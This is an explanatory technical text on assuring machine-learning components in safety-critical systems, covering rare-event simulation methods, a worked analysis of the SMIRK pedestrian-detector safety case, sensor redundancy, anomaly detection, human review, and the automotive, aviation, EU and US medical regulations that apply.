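In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) describe the seemingly endless supply of low-probability situations as a critical bottleneck. Simulation can partly overcome this, because engineers can make rare conditions common and then correct the results for the conditions' true frequency.

#### Importance sampling

Suppose a simulated car crashes whenever its sensor's error exceeds five standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens about 2.9 times in ten million runs, so estimating the rate to within about 10% by plain sampling would take roughly 350 million runs.

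Importance sampling draws the errors from a different distribution, such as one centred on five standard deviations, so that about half the runs crash. Each crash then gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability density of the error x under normal conditions and q(x) is its density in the simulation. The average weight, counting runs without a crash as zero, estimates the true crash rate. In this example, importance sampling reaches the same precision with about 570 runs.

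The reduction in testing depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the car also crashes when the error is more than four standard deviations in the other direction. These crashes are about 110 times as common as those the engineers know about, but the altered simulation would almost never produce one. Its estimate would therefore be about 110 times too low, yet the calculated margin of error would still be small. Adding 100,000 runs under normal conditions would have about a 96% chance of revealing at least one of the missing crashes. That check would usually miss a failure region as rare as the known one.

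#### Staged simulation

A staged simulation splits a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. Engineers might run 1,000 encounters between a car and a pedestrian, keep the 100 that came closest to a collision, and start 1,000 new runs from the moments when they came closest. If a tenth of the runs pass each of six such stages, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Under ideal conditions, the 6,000 runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match it.

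A staged search works only if failures give some warning. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stayed high until just before it lost the ring. A search guided by that estimate would have thrown out the games KataGo was about to lose. Similarly, a detector may suddenly stop recognising a pedestrian in a run that looked safe a moment before.

#### Results from driving simulations

Speed-ups on realistic tasks vary widely. Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues reported in 2018 that importance sampling made the evaluation of a simulated motorway driver 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling. Feng, Liu and colleagues reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times in *Nature* in 2023, after training simulated drivers to behave dangerously at critical moments and correcting for how rarely real drivers do so. In both cases, the accuracy of the result depends on the model of how other drivers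 normally behave. If that model makes a dangerous manoeuvre ten times too rare, the estimated rate of crashes it causes will be about ten times too low, and adding more runs will not correct this error.

A newer line of research tries to make failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, proposes fine-tuning AI agents for this purpose. Any such forecast has to extrapolate from failures that testers have observed to rarer ones they haven't. Butler and Finelli warned against this in 1993 because a model that fits failures seen once in 1,000 hours may be badly wrong about those that occur once in a billion hours, and no feasible test would expose the error.

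## Building a safety argument around a fallible classifier

Because testing alone cannot show that a learned system meets the strictest safety targets, engineers combine test results with other evidence in a safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a safety case as a body of evidence and a clear, defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Some regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control require one.

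A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians". Engineers split it into smaller claims until evidence such as a test report can support each one directly. They also state the context and the assumptions, often in a tree diagram that uses a standard set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. If an assumption turns out to be false, a reader can see which claims depend on it.

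### Why the usual route for software breaks down

For ordinary software, an engineer writes a requirement such as "sound the alarm above 130 km/h", identifies the lines of code that implement it, and tests them. Reviewers read the code, and a tool checks that the tests ran every line.

A neural network has no such lines. The pedestrian detector described below has about 7.5 million weights, and none of them implements "recognise children". Its training examples take the place of a detailed specification, because nobody can write down what a person looks like in pixels. Measuring which lines of code have run doesn't help either, because processing a single image runs nearly all of the network's code.

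Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, concluded that code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply to deep networks, although ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, relies on both. Engineers following the standard rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development.

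The nuclear industry has the same difficulty. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK nuclear regulator, says that hazards are very hard to analyse when behaviour isn't specified. It adds that if a system keeps learning in use, its developers would have to show that every possible change is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. The systems discussed here therefore stop learning before release.

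### A pedestrian detector from claim to evidence

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that a Swedish team built for a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for its learned component, released with the code and data. The team followed AMLAS, a University of York method set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The method has six stages, covering scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and the team produced 34 pieces of documentation.

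When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, the program sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. If YOLOv5 finds a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. Simple rules then reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If every check passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

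The main claim is that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The learned component must find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. The team took the 93% from an example in the York guidance and checked in simulation that it was good enough, rather than deriving it from an acceptable rate of deaths.

Engineers from a company that had not developed the detector tested it on 208,884 new simulated images and concluded that it met every requirement. In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, the car braked as soon as the radar gave an alert. It still hit the pedestrian in two of the drives because the person started too close. These collisions don't contradict the main claim, which is only that the car will brake.

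The table shows how an unknown blind spot could defeat each step. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not faults found in SMIRK.

| Step in the argument | Evidence for SMIRK | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Clear daylight, an empty rural road, at most one pedestrian, speeds up to 70 km/h | Nobody listed a condition that matters, such as wet asphalt after rain |
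| Subgroup tests | Separate scores for men, women, children, runners, walkers and people at the edge of the image | The failing group is not on the list, such as people pushing bicycles |
| Stress tests | 25 drives that cover every pair of listed conditions, repeated with small random changes | The failure needs three conditions together |
| Second sensor | The radar must detect the object first | The radar misses a person, so the program never checks the camera |
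| Anomaly detector | It rejected every cube and pyramid in the final image test | It rejects a real person who looks unusual |
| Fallback | The driver can brake | The driver has come to rely on the system |
| Monitoring in use | None, because SMIRK runs only in a simulator | The car passes close to a person it missed, and nobody records it |

The number of images also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The simulator had eight human figures, and the team used three for training, two for internal tests and three for the final test. The 208,884 images therefore provide a lot of evidence about distance and angle but little about people's appearance. The requirements cover only upright people, so the safety case does not cover someone who has fallen in the road.

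#### A failing group inside a passing average

In the final test, YOLOv5 alone missed the pedestrian in 165 (0.18%) of the images where the pedestrian was within 50 metres. Adding the anomaly detector raised the number of misses to 2,927 (3.2%), because the detector rejected real people. This was still below the 7% limit, so the component passed.

The published breakdown shows that 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were of male pedestrians, and the only man in the final test was a construction worker. Each of the three pedestrians appears in about a third of the images, so the component missed the worker in roughly 8% of the images that showed him within 50 metres, which is above the limit. Borg and colleagues identified children as the most troublesome group and showed that the requirements held for them, with a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres.

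The likely cause is that the training data contained only three people, all in casual or business clothes, so a man dressed for roadworks differed too much from them. SMIRK also treats any object it has rejected once as an anomaly from then on, so a single wrong rejection of a person can stop it from braking for them at all.

The simulated drives did not expose the problem. Four of the 25 involved the construction worker, and the team repeated each once with small changes, so he appeared in eight drives. The car braked in all eight. If each drive had an 8% chance of failure, all eight would still succeed about half the time.

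Another result passes only because the safety case gives two different limits. The written requirement allows the component to miss the pedestrian more than once in up to 1% of five-image sequences, while the results table allows 3%. The measured figure was 2.3%. One of the limits may be a misprint, but a safety assessor would need to know which. Outsiders can find such problems in SMIRK because the team published so much detail, which companies rarely do for their own products.

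### Independent channels and shared errors

Adding a second sensor reduces one kind of error and increases another. Which error falls depends on how the system combines the sensors' outputs. Suppose a radar and a camera each miss 1% of pedestrians and raise a false alarm for 1% of harmless objects, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
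| Both sensors must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.01% | 1.99% |

SMIRK brakes only when its radar and camera system agree, so the radar prevents needless braking but cannot make the car brake for a pedestrian the camera system misses. According to SMIRK's hazard analysis, a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system missed but can do nothing about a sudden stop it causes by mistake. This gives some support for requiring agreement, but the reasoning depends on an attentive driver and would not hold in a driverless car.

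The figure of 0.01% also depends on the errors being independent. Safety engineers often allow for shared causes with a factor β, the share of one channel's failures that also affect the other. If each channel fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

βp + (1 − β)²p².

With p = 1% and β = 10%, the joint failure rate is 0.11%, about eleven times the figure for independent channels. Making each channel ten times as reliable reduces the joint failure rate by a factor of about ten, not a hundred, because nearly all the remaining failures are shared.

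Channels that use different physical principles should share fewer errors. Glare can blind two cameras at once but doesn't affect radar. Different sensors may still feed the same tracking software, though, and a fault there could affect both channels. To show that β is small, a team has to observe how often both channels fail together. The SMIRK tests could not provide this evidence because the simulator gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, so a small child was no harder for the radar to detect than an adult.

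### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) note in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* that image classifiers often give confident answers to images unlike their training data. Many systems therefore add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Because the autoencoder learned from the training images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects the detection if the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt images exceeds 0.004.

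The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed too little of the image to stand out. They then gave it only the area around the detected object, which left out the rest of the scene. Results were also unreliable at close range, so SMIRK switches the check off for objects within ten metres.

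With the anomaly detector, false detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, but the component missed a real person in 2,762 more images. Roughly half of the original 330 false detections were pyramids. The rest were mostly children that YOLOv5 had outlined badly, and braking for them would have been correct. Because the mix of people and shapes in the test was arbitrary, these counts don't show which error would be more common on a road. They do show that an anomaly detector can introduce a new hazard.

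The check also examines only objects that YOLOv5 has already labelled as pedestrians, so it cannot catch a person whom YOLOv5 overlooks. Checking every input would avoid that problem but would still miss blind spots where the input looks ordinary, such as an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a chest drain.

A system also needs something safe to do when it receives an unfamiliar input. Screening software can refer the patient to a specialist, but a car at 70 km/h has no such fallback, because both braking and carrying on can hurt someone.

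### Human review

Sending uncertain cases to a person helps with errors that the classifier makes with low confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors, 60 of them with confidence below the limit for review, and reviewers correct 80% of those 60. Then 52 errors remain, including 40 that no reviewer saw.

Human reviewers often accept a classifier's wrong answers. In a 2023 experiment in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

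People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. Improving a classifier makes its errors rarer, so the person checking it may become worse at noticing them.

Adelard says operators may need to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can recognise the signs of a failing AI system. That requires training and enough time to intervene. A reviewer can also record an opinion before seeing the classifier's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence the opinion, but this loses most of the time the classifier was supposed to save. Whichever arrangement a hospital chooses, its safety case needs a measured error rate for the person and the classifier working together.

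### Limited domains and staged release

An operating domain reduces the number of situations that a classifier must handle, but nobody can describe one completely. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* points out that the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so a written domain can only coarsely describe the relevant part of the world. For example, "clear daylight" does not specify the length of the shadows or the colour of a pedestrian's coat.

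A limit also protects people only if the system can detect when it has crossed that limit. A company can reliably enforce a map boundary, but a limit on operating in fog is harder to enforce because fog impairs the sensors that have to detect it.

Staged release limits the harm from failures that remain. By the rule of three, a company that has completed n trips without a failure could still expect up to 3N/n failures in the next N trips under the same conditions. After 10,000 such trips, it must be prepared for up to 30 failures in the next 100,000, or up to six in the next 20,000. This favours small steps where a failure could kill someone. Updates also need to be released in stages, as the release behind Waymo's school-bus violations showed.

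The stages are useful only if somebody notices the failures. Before release, developers can run the software in "shadow mode", in which it makes decisions without controlling the car. If the driver brakes hard for something that the software ignored, the car can record a probable miss. A driverless car has no driver to compare the software with, so the company must rely on other sensors, passengers or the public to detect misses.

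Reporting rules can also leave out important events. A 2021 US federal order required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, so it did not cover a car that illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

### What the main standards and laws require

| Document | Main requirement or recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Reduce hazards that arise without any fault | International standard, published in 2022 |
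| ISO/PAS 8800 | Manage the safety of AI components in road vehicles | Specification published in 2024, not yet a full standard |
| UL 4600 | Make a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver | Voluntary US standard, third edition published in 2023 |
| AMLAS | Build a safety case for a learned component | Voluntary guidance, published in 2021 |
| European aviation agency's guidance | Show that machine learning in aviation is trustworthy | First issued in 2021, extended in 2024; detailed specifications proposed in 2025 |
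| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | In force, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US medical-device guidance | Plan for updates and monitor performance | Guidance on updates final in 2024; broader draft issued in 2025 |

#### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers dangers caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, while ISO 21448 covers those that arise even when a car works as designed. For example, a car may drive through a junction because its network misclassifies a new type of stop sign that was missing from the training data.

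Engineers following ISO 21448 look for unknown dangerous scenarios, add them to the known ones and reduce the risk from each. Clause 11 requires them to show that the risk from the scenarios still unknown is acceptably low, and clause 13 requires monitoring after release. The standard lets companies decide how to gather enough evidence and doesn't provide a way to measure unknown blind spots. It also excludes deliberate attacks.

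ISO/PAS 8800 supplements both standards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes its process as a cycle in which developers begin with a safety argument and requirements for the AI system, then manage the data and build the model, and repeat the steps as they learn more. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the specification to software that estimates a battery's charge, and explains that the first step is to decide which parts ISO 26262 still covers.

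*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already converted an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for its AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and asks a person to take over when necessary. The conversion is difficult because the harm from a 7% miss rate depends on how the misses are distributed. If they are random, the chance of missing someone five times in a row is about 1.7 in a million, but if the network always misses the same 7% of people, the car never brakes for them.

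*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor ISO 21448 yet fully addresses the use of language models in vehicles. One of its examples is a delayed steering command, which can be dangerous even if it is correct.

UL 4600 requires a safety case but sets no passing score or minimum number of test miles. It also requires companies to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. If SMIRK's safety case claimed that the system misses no more than 7% of nearby pedestrians in any group, the figure for construction workers would show the claim was false, even if no accident had occurred.

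#### Aviation

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the European aviation agency's first guidance, which covers applications that assist a person. The guidance's 2024 edition added systems that work with a person as a team. Starting with these two kinds of system lets the agency gain experience while a pilot or controller can still overrule the software, although the experiments on human review show that this safeguard is imperfect.

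#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, make it resilient to errors, for example with backups, and protect it against attacks, including adversarial examples. Because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and sets no numerical limits, much depends on the technical standards that fill in the details.

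The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as those that screen job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply Article 15 directly to cars but leaves them to vehicle-approval law, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

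#### US medical devices

A software update can invalidate earlier tests. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance, a manufacturer can describe its planned changes in advance, explain how it will test each one and assess the risks. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A broader draft guidance from January 2025 recommends reporting results for subgroups of patients and planning how to monitor performance after release. A monitoring plan might have exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model sooner, had the guidance applied to it. Subgroup results still depend on someone choosing the right subgroups.

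### Should a learned component carry a critical function?

Some engineers would keep learned components out of the most critical functions. Nobody can specify such a component fully, inspect its reasoning or test it long enough to meet the strictest limits, and one blind spot affects every copy. IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, recommends against using AI to correct faults above its lowest integrity level. These engineers would let a network propose an action, but only if a simpler, verifiable mechanism can prevent harm.

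Relying on a simple check instead of a learned component is the safest design wherever the check can recognise the danger. An emergency brake that stops for any solid object doesn't have to classify the object, so the network's blind spots matter much less. But the brake may also stop the car for a steel plate on the road, and another vehicle could then hit it from behind. Other tasks have no simple check. Nobody can write a short, verifiable program that reads a police officer's gestures or finds a tumour, so excluding learned components from those tasks means leaving them to people.

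The opposing argument is that nobody can specify or inspect a human driver either, yet authorities license people after a short test and then judge them by their record on the road. If a self-driving fleet causes far fewer serious injuries than human drivers do, as Waymo's published figures indicate, then keeping it off the road until engineers can explain every component would lead to avoidable deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made a similar case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of the futures they simulated, introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

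The argument from a fleet's safety record is strong once the record is long, but it can't justify the first release, when there is no record. A system that is safer than a person on average can also be more dangerous for a particular group, such as construction workers. And after a major update, the earlier record is weaker evidence that the system is safe. The safety argument needs evidence from components most in these three cases.

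A comparison with people can therefore replace more of the evidence about components when failures are more common. In eye screening, a trial with a few thousand patients can compare the software with specialists before a hospital relies on it. A car company can compare injuries only after tens of millions of miles, so it needs a strong safety case at the start and can rely more on the record later. Failures of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown should be so rare that a useful comparison will never be possible, but a simple limit on temperature or pressure can trigger the shutdown without a classifier.
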